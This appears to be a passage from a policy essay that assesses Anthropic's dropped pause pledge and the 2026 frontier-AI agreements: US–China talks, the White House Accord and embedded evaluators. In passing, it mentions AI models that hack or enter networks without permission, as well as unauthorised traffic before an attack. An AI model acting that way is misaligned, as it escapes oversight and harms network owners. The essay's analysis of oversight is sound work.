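Karnofsky recognized that governments might treat RSPs as sufficient, and he wrote that regulation should almost certainly be stricter. But he thought that if the public wanted strict rules, legislators would treat RSPs as a minimum. If the public did not want them, he thought a conditional promise to pause would still be valuable in itself. He disliked the idea of opposing an improvement because others might mistake it for a solution.

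Leahy and Gabe thought people were already making this mistake. They reported that when they argued for a halt, people told them there was an acceptable way to keep building more powerful AI. They accused supporters of RSPs of lying by hiding their belief that progress should stop. One reader replied that someone who wants a $20 hourly minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15. That is a good answer to the charge of dishonesty, at least for Karnofsky, who said in the same post that he would have the world pause if it were up to him. It does not address the complaint about how audiences understood RSPs, although Leahy and Gabe's only evidence for that was their own conversations.

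Campos made the more specific criticism that RSPs let a company call its risks acceptable without saying how large they were. Nuclear regulators, by contrast, state how often they will tolerate damage to a reactor's core, such as once in 10,000 years of operation. Anthropic had also kept an escape clause for emergencies in which a reckless rival was about to cause a catastrophe. Campos thought this clause destroyed the commitment. In October 2024 Anthropic broadened the clause so that the company could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous level of ability without equivalent safeguards.

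### Anthropic drops its pledge

In February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause if it could not keep the risks acceptable. The table compares the old policy with the new one.

| | Before February 2026 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall short | Anthropic pauses, unless it uses the escape clause | Anthropic may continue, but explains its reasoning in a public report |
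| Defences against theft by state hackers | A future requirement for Anthropic | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Plans for stronger safeguards | Required levels, with the highest largely undefined | Published goals that are not binding |
| Assessment of overall risk | No regular report | A report every three to six months |

Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so they were too weak to persuade other companies or governments to act. Second, politicians had become more interested in growth and competition than in safety. Third, Anthropic might not be able to meet the highest requirements alone. It cited a RAND report which found that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them,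 but it said this would have gone against the purpose of the policy.

Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, led the rewrite. He argued that RSPs had never depended on a voluntary pause and that their main purpose was to make companies work harder on safeguards. He credited Anthropic's policy with much stronger defences against users who try to trick its models into helping with weapons. This is an insider's judgment, but he gives specifics, describing the departments that had to cooperate and how the policy gave them a common goal.

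He thought the more demanding requirements had begun to do harm. Anthropic's leaders believed its models had a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to be ready without slowing down severely, perhaps for years. If Anthropic slowed down alone, he expected it to look deluded while its rivals raised money and hired more easily. He regretted that the original policy had given such a strong impression of a unilateral promise.

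Critics answered that Anthropic's staff had encouraged that impression. One said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast". He added that if Anthropic had meant its promise to depend on what rivals did, it could have said so plainly. Others said people had chosen jobs because of the pledge. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in this but was surprised by how few specifics he had seen. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi treated the change as a question of trust, noting that Anthropic had abandoned a commitment not to proceed when it would be dangerous to do so.

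Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They thought it was better for a company to admit that it would not keep a promise than to leave the promise in place, and they valued the new reports. But they warned that Anthropic would still set its own goals and judge its own progress, and that other companies might copy the weaker promises without the reports. They also thought Anthropic should push harder for regulation if, as it said, no company could solve the problem alone.

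The critics have the better case about the promise, because an escape clause in a footnote does not excuse a company for letting people believe it would pause. Karnofsky's argument against keeping the old policy is stronger. Under that policy, a company that expected to break its pledge would have had a reason to play down the danger.

Nine months later, on 30 November 2026, Anthropic nonetheless announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models and put off early training of the next one by six weeks. It also introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model to research its successors. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, which is some evidence that investors do not always punish caution.

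In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi remained unconvinced because Anthropic was still racing towards superintelligence and its best practices still seemed "woefully inadequate". Anthropic's delay shows that a company can slow down without a pledge. But Anthropic chose the delay and can end it at any time, whereas a pledge matters most when a company would rather not keep it.

### Was it wrong to support the policies in 2023?

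Whether the 2026 change should make a supporter of the policy reconsider depends on what they expected. Suppose that in 2023 a judge valued a pledge to pause at 40 points if Anthropic kept it, and the extra work on safeguards at another 5. A judge who took the pledge at face value would have scored the policy at 45. One who gave the pledge a one-in-five chance of surviving commercial pressure would have scored it at 13 (a fifth of 40, plus 5). The 2026 change shows that 45 was far too high, but it gives the second judge little reason to reconsider.

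Supporters who presented the pledge as binding cannot blame later events for their mistake. Campos had already pointed to the escape clause in October 2023, and anyone could see that a company could rewrite a policy it had written itself.

It is harder to say what RSPs displaced. One critic estimated that about 60 percent of the talent and money in AI safety had gone into developing tests and the conditional promises based on them. Another participant in the discussion thought this was too high. If the same effort could have won legal limits on training, settling for RSPs gave up a lot. Karnofsky replied that he had seen almost no political appetite for such limits. Neither side can show whether the effort would have succeeded, because nobody tried it on a comparable scale.

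As a first step, RSPs led to more transparency but very little restraint. They led to laws in California, New York and the European Union that now require frontier developers to have safety frameworks. But Karnofsky concedes that no government has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under set conditions. A commenter disagreed, pointing out that the EU's code of practice tells developers to proceed only if the risks are acceptable. In practice, though, the developer decides whether the risks are acceptable, using much the same methods as in an RSP.

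### Demanding the impossible

People can also misuse the tests to block an agreement. A senator who wants no limits on AI can demand certainty that the other side has not hidden a single cluster of chips, knowing that no inspector can provide it. A company that opposes a national law can insist that only a global treaty would work, then say that a global treaty is unrealistic. They sound more serious about safety than the people trying to reach an agreement, but they get what they want if it fails.

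Opponents of an agreement can distort the same tests that defenders do. They can compare the proposed agreement with a perfect treaty that nobody has offered, just as defenders can exaggerate how bad things would be without an agreement. They may also treat any gap in coverage as fatal without estimating how much activity would move through it, while defenders may ignore the gap altogether.

A demanding standard can be legitimate. Campos wanted developers to show that their risks were below a stated level, which may be impossible for the most powerful systems. But he said what he would accept and listed changes that would make him view RSPs more favourably. If a danger is large and poorly understood, it may be right to say that nobody can yet meet the standard and that developers should wait.

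A negotiator can test whether objectors really want a better agreement by asking for the weakest text they would sign. Those who do can usually name one, even if it is far from the present offer, while those who want no agreement will tend to avoid the question or make a new demand each time the other side meets an old one. The test can be unfair to people who object to any such agreement on principle, but they can say so openly.

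### Safeguards for the judge

The most useful precaution is to write down the criteria before the talks begin, when nobody knows which ones will favour the offer. But criteria fixed in advance can turn out to be bad. Anthropic found that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the danger was low, but the tests did not show that the danger was high either. Anthropic then supported a laboratory trial, and the result was still ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they end. A judge should therefore be free to correct the criteria, but should publish the date and reason for each change and score the offer under both versions.

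Judges should also say what result would change their minds. A supporter of the 45-day pact might promise to withdraw support if, after a year, members tested for no longer than similar companies outside it. An opponent of a compute cap might promise to accept it if inspectors could enter every large data centre. People may then try to improve the measured result for its own sake, or avoid measuring at all. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because that would have triggered costly safeguards or a pause. Whoever takes the measurement should therefore not stand to lose from the result.

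It helps if the judge has no stake in the answer. One critic of the 2026 change complained that people were not mentioning financial conflicts of interest, such as the one Karnofsky has through his marriage. A stake doesn't make an argument wrong, and campaigners also have reputations to protect. But outsiders know less, and Karnofsky could describe how the policy worked inside the company because he worked there. Anthropic says there are no well-established organisations to review its risk reports, and it requires an outside review only in narrow circumstances. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, the power to request such reviews and approve the reviewers, which makes the reviewers more independent of management but not of the company.

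Any endorsement should come with a date for reviewing it. According to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*, Anthropic will reassess its training delay in January and extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress. In February 2026 it also promised to build, by January 2027, an internal method of finding weaknesses in its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, one at least as effective as its outside bounty hunters. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished this work in October. Outsiders can at least see what it promised and when, though Anthropic graded the result itself.

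A review can weaken a commitment as easily as strengthen it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions in less than three years, and one of them dropped the pledge to pause. Making commitments harder to loosen than to tighten, for example by requiring an outside body to approve any loosening, would partly address this, but a company will then promise less to begin with.

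Someone who endorses a weak agreement should also name what is missing from it. Campos suggested that every RSP begin by stating that its supporters "can't show they are sufficient to manage catastrophic risks", and refer readers to policies that would be sufficient. Anthropic's new policy partly does this by separating what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

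Readers can easily miss such warnings. One reader complained that Karnofsky spent only one sentence, two-thirds of the way through a long post, saying that society cannot leave the matter to companies. A group should therefore state what a pact lacks in the same sentence as its support: "We support this pact because it adds about 19 days of testing, but it does not cover models that companies use internally, and we will oppose its renewal in two years unless it does." Negotiators will like this less than plain praise, and they may not invite the group to the next round.

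## The agreements of 2026 put to the tests

Three sets of promises about frontier AI date from the last months of 2026. The United States and China agreed to hold talks and to warn each other of incidents. Six American companies signed the White House Accord. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. All three were still being worked out in early December, so some of the six questions can't be answered yet.

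### What Washington and Beijing announced in September

Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September. Both governments then announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for AI-related incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) covers both in two sentences, and the White House fact sheet gave only slightly more detail. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would have to tell the other.

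The two accounts agree on substance but use different terms for the technology. The White House said both sides will call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua kept writing "artificial intelligence". Business Standard reported that Trump ordered officials on 29 September to propose a federal definition of "super intelligence" within 60 days. If they define it more narrowly than AI, the two governments could disagree about what the channel covers.

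American and Chinese teams had already discussed AI during trade consultations before the summit, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The agreement therefore deserves credit mainly for the channel and for a schedule that makes it harder to let the talks lapse.

Both governments said the next round of the dialogue would take place in or before November, but it is unclear whether it did. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington had established the dialogue and expected to exchange methods for testing models before release. He described the channel as one the two countries were still setting up, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Nine days later, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported only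 an agreement "in principle" to explore a way of notifying each other. The article mentions the first meeting of a new US–China Board of Trade, held on 13 November, but no meeting on AI.

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the two had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. None of the written statements released after the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

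The Chinese account is compatible with Bessent's but does not confirm it. Global Times (2026), a state newspaper, reported that Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. The report did not mention military decisions, and it presented the remark as Xi's proposal rather than a joint promise. Trump, in a third version, spoke of "joint guardrails" and said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*).

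Bessent used different wordings in the same interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human. An officer who launches a swarm of drones that then choose their own targets would break the first version but satisfy the second. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

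The narrower version probably changes very little, because neither country seems likely to start a major operation without any human taking part. The more realistic danger is that a human takes part without deciding anything. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that, without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. He also said that China's military wants AI to decide faster than its adversaries. In September the Pentagon also announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its own use of AI and drones, according to Frudd.

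The Shenzhen understanding is weaker than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, which each country could keep for its own reasons. In a fast conventional battle, each side may gain by removing the human from the decision, so the promise would need checks. But an outsider who knows that an officer pressed a button cannot tell whether the officer thought about it first.

### Is the incident channel worth having?

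The channel does better than the Shenzhen understanding, mainly because neither side gains much by cheating. Its weakness is that a warning helps only if the developer tells its government, the government decides to warn its rival, and the rival believes the warning in time. If each step works 70 percent of the time when the previous one has worked, only about 34 percent of serious incidents will lead to a useful warning.

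That would still be a gain if there would otherwise have been no warning. It does nothing about racing and little about loss of control. The two governments also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The military channel might be as useful as the new AI channel in a crisis that AI helped to cause, so anyone judging the agreement should not credit the AI channel with every misunderstanding the two countries avoid.

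The United States does not seem to have traded technology for the channel. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. Bessent said afterwards that Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Critics who apply ITIF's test therefore have little to object to. But Beijing threatened countermeasures over the new chip rules, and it could retaliate through the AI talks.

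Refusal would probably have led to the same informal talks as before. Neither government showed any sign that it was ready to offer more. Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and China has publicly committed only to dialogue and the channel. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) shows that Beijing at least welcomed the format.

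Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They would also have to deal with tariff cuts and a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027, which may leave little time for AI. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that one measure of success is whether earlier agreements turn into working arrangements. By that measure, a named contact on each side and one successful test message would be worth more than another statement by the two presidents.

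### The text of the White House Accord

Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Trump published it on social media the same day, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*. The text is one page long, and its subtitle is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* lays out its four layers:

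1. **Controls.** Each company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. The text names cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team.** Its members check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** This person or firm independently assesses the controls.
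4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive the reports from the internal team and the auditor, and make sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to develop standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty, names no agency to supervise it and contains no penalties.

Companies were already doing much of this. The earlier voluntary commitments, published by the White House as *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), included internal and external "red-teaming" (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) on biological and cyber risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies that had published policies for testing their models and limiting severe risks. Many developers also have internal safety teams, as the law firm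 Crowell & Moring notes in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

The audit is probably the largest addition. A red team tests whether a model can do something dangerous, while the accord's auditor would check whether the company would notice and respond if it did. The hacking clause is also useful because the controls apply during training as well as after release.

State law may soon require some of what the accord covers. Illinois has passed a law that requires safety audits, and California created a process in October for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. Once such laws bind a company, the accord deserves credit only for what it adds to them.

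### Dates but no auditors

The White House announced a timetable after the administration met the six companies on 3 December. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), but the announcement did not name one. They also promised minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then.

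The dates are an improvement, because outsiders can now see if a company is late. But the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, which is an odd order because a company may have to settle what the auditor will examine before it has decided what counts as good enough. The technical controls are further behind, since the companies only have to announce "a roadmap and timeline" for them by the end of December, in the White House wording quoted in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026).

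In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026) objects that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI audits, so she has an interest in strict rules for auditors, but her criticism is sound. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls, give it a narrow assignment and publish a favourable result, and it would have kept the same promise as a company that invited a hostile expert to examine everything.

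*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes four choices that anyone designing such a scheme must make: what the audit covers, who does it, how often, and what confidential information the auditors may see. The accord leaves all four to the companies.

The less often auditors check, the later they find problems. If a control is equally likely to fail on any day of the year and the audit always catches the failure, a yearly audit finds it six months late on average, and a quarterly one about six weeks late. Six months is nearly the whole lead that Finke assumes the United States has over China. Desai mentions a new certification for AI agents that includes quarterly retesting, so frequent checks are already commercially available.

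An auditor who finds something serious only has to tell the company. The accord doesn't require anyone to publish the report or send it to the government, and it doesn't specify what the board must do about a bad result. It lacks most of what an industry pact needs when safety costs money, because the company chooses and pays its own inspector, loses nothing by ignoring a finding, and faces no authority that can step in.

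### First step or substitute for a law?

The accord contains one sentence about its future: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." It gives no date or triggering condition for doing so. Still, the companies have signed a list of duties that a legislature could copy, and they would find it awkward to call those duties unworkable. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, already contains many of the same principles, including outside evaluation.

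*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes the accord as in many ways a positive step and as a path towards a standard for self-regulation. People who want a law may see that path as a diversion, because fewer legislators will think the FRONTIER Act is necessary if self-regulation appears to work.

The accord's standards meetings also carry a legal risk. According to Crowell & Moring, plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits accusing AI developers of coordinating to "pace" development. Members who fear further suits may limit the meetings to testing methods, which are legally safer to discuss than release dates but also require smaller concessions from them.

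A single company would have gained little by refusing to sign, because the other five would have gone ahead and it would have lost its say in the standards. If all six had refused, pressure for a law might have increased, but probably not on the president, who praised "self-policing". Congress is a better prospect for a law, since Trump's party lost ground in the November elections. Legislators can still pass a stricter law under the accord, provided they do not treat the accord as a reason to wait.

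### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September, Dario Amodei called for a global slowdown in the development of advanced AI, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, endorsed the idea, according to Sputnik. Anthropic also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, which it could do alone. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Each pledge is a company's public promise about its own conduct, so the company can withdraw it.

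The baseline is outside testing shortly before a release, which Britain's AI Security Institute already does under voluntary agreements. If such a tester gets 30 days with each of four new models a year, it has 120 days of access, usually to models that are nearly finished. An evaluator embedded in the company could be there all year and could fill the main gap in a release rule by watching how the company uses a model long before any customer sees it.

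It might also reveal problems sooner. An evaluator with access to OpenAI's records might have pressed the company's engineers, before the July attack on Hugging Face, to explain the unauthorised traffic they noticed in May. The evaluator might equally have missed how serious the traffic was, since the engineers knew the system better.

How much either company has carried out is unclear. The value of the pledges also depends on terms that remain uncertain:

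- whether the evaluators see every internal model, or only those the company selects
- whether they may report a danger to a government or the public without permission
- who pays them, and who can send them away

The pledges would go well beyond the accord if the answers are good, but if they are bad, the evaluators would be little more than consultants with access to the company. Even on good terms, the evaluators would have no power to stop a training run. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a later contract to include that power.

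Working inside a company can also make an evaluator less independent. Someone who spends a year helping engineers fix faults may be grading their own advice, which is the conflict Desai warns of. Replacing the evaluators every year or two would reduce this risk, though each new team would need time to learn how the company works.

The accord lets a company use an "auditor or evaluator", so Anthropic and OpenAI might present the same people as fulfilling both the accord and their September pledges. A judge who credits each agreement with a new layer of scrutiny would then count those people twice. At the other four companies, the accord's outside check does not overlap with the September pledges, so it may add more there.

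Each company made its offer alone, so no rival or government could refuse it, but the organisations that supply the evaluators can refuse. If a respected group declined to work under a gag clause, the company might improve the terms, because it wants the group's reputation as well as its work, or it might hire someone less demanding. The group should therefore refuse only over terms that would make its presence misleading, such as a ban on saying that it was denied access.

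### The agreements side by side

The table lists the incident channel separately from the Shenzhen understanding because their results on the same tests are so different. "Unknown" marks what could not be settled by early December 2026.

| Question | US–China dialogue and channel | Shenzhen understanding | White House Accord | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change from the baseline | Some: AI talks had begun, but the channel is new | Very little, on the narrower wording | Modest: mainly audits of controls | Could be large; terms **unknown** |
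| Distance from enough | Useful against accidental war, far from enough on racing | Far: no rule on how much a human must decide | Far: a bad audit need not stop anything | Far: access without power to stop work |
| Gaps | No definition of an incident; other countries | "Major" and "involved" undefined | Developers that did not sign; no limit on pace | Every developer except two |
| Detection in time | Few checks needed; speed of warnings **unknown** | No evident way to check | Frequency and scope of audits **unknown** | Potentially quick; right to report outside **unknown** |
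| Room to grow | Further talks planned; November round **unknown** | Little without a written text | Standards meetings and new dates, but no date for a law | Could become a contract or a legal duty |
| What refusal would have brought | Probably the informal talks as before | Probably no change | For one company, less influence; effect on Congress **unknown** | For an evaluator, better terms or a laxer replacement |

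None of the 2026 agreements limits the size of a training run or the number of chips, so all are far from both Plan A and the MIRI draft. None is obviously harmful by itself. The most serious objection, which applies mainly to the accord, is that an agreement could take the place of something stronger.

### Why two careful judges can disagree

Suppose two judges care most about loss of control and accept the same facts. They value a sufficient agreement at 100 points and agree on how strong each actual agreement is compared with it. They also agree on each agreement's running costs and on how it changes the chance of a sufficient agreement later. But one thinks benefit is proportional to strength, while the other thinks an agreement has no direct benefit until it reaches 70 percent of the strength of a sufficient one.

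Raising the chance of a sufficient agreement by one percentage point is worth about 1 point to both. The next table uses invented numbers and combines the two US–China understandings.

| Agreement | Strength | Cost | Change in the chance of a sufficient agreement | Proportional verdict | Threshold verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China understandings | 4 | 1 | +3 | 6 | 2 |
| White House Accord | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 | −2 |
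| Embedded evaluators | 6 | 1 | +2 | 7 | 1 |

The judge who believes in proportional benefit approves of all three and likes the accord best, because it covers six companies. The judge who believes in a threshold rejects the accord and ranks the US–China understandings first. These understandings reduce the danger least by themselves, but any sufficient agreement would need both governments, and officials who have handled a real incident together may find it easier to negotiate one. Embedded evaluators come second because they could teach developers and inspectors to work in the same building, which a later treaty would probably require.

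The zero for the accord is the most doubtful number in the table. It rests on the assumption that the chance of the accord becoming a law balances the chance of it displacing one. If the accord raised the chance of a sufficient agreement by more than 2 points, the threshold judge would support it. If it lowered that chance by more than 8 points, even the proportional judge would oppose it. Both should therefore watch what the six companies do about the FRONTIER Act. The accord looks more likely to lead to a law if the companies support strict rules on auditors, and more likely to displace one if they cite it as proof that Congress need not act.

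The ranking also depends on which danger the judge fears most. Each misunderstanding the incident channel clears up may reduce the risk of an accidental war, even if only a threshold agreement could prevent loss of control. A judge who mainly fears accidental war could therefore rate the channel well above 4 and the company promises close to zero.

### The terms most worth adding

The most useful addition to the incident channel would be a short written rule on what to report and how fast. For example, the two governments could agree that each will warn the other within 24 hours of learning that an AI system has entered a network in the other's country without permission. Each would also need to require its own developers to report such incidents to it, as Trump's task force has already demanded of American companies. If a legal duty made a developer 95 percent likely to tell its government,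 up from 70 percent, the share of incidents that lead to a useful warning would rise from 34 to 47 percent.

Both governments should publish a joint text of the Shenzhen understanding that states which decisions a human must make and what the human must know before making them. If Beijing will not sign one, other governments should treat the understanding as only Bessent's description of a conversation. The Miami summit is an obvious occasion to ask for the text, since neither side would have to give up chips or money.

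The best single addition to the accord would be to require auditors to tell a named government office about any serious problem that a company has not fixed within, say, 30 days. This would give an outside authority reason to act and encourage the company to fix the problem before then. Companies may show auditors less if the auditors report everything they find to the government, but the 30 days would let companies fix most faults in private. A second term, if the companies accept one, should bar any firm from auditing controls that it helped to design. The companies could adopt both terms by 31 January, when their minimum standards are due, although the government would first have to choose the office.

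Anthropic and OpenAI could turn their pledges into contracts with their evaluators. A two-year contract could guarantee the evaluator access to each model from its first internal use, and bar the company from ending the arrangement because it disliked a finding. A court could then enforce the pledges. Neither company would have to wait for the other or for Congress, and the antitrust risk would be small because each would be contracting with its evaluator, not a competitor.
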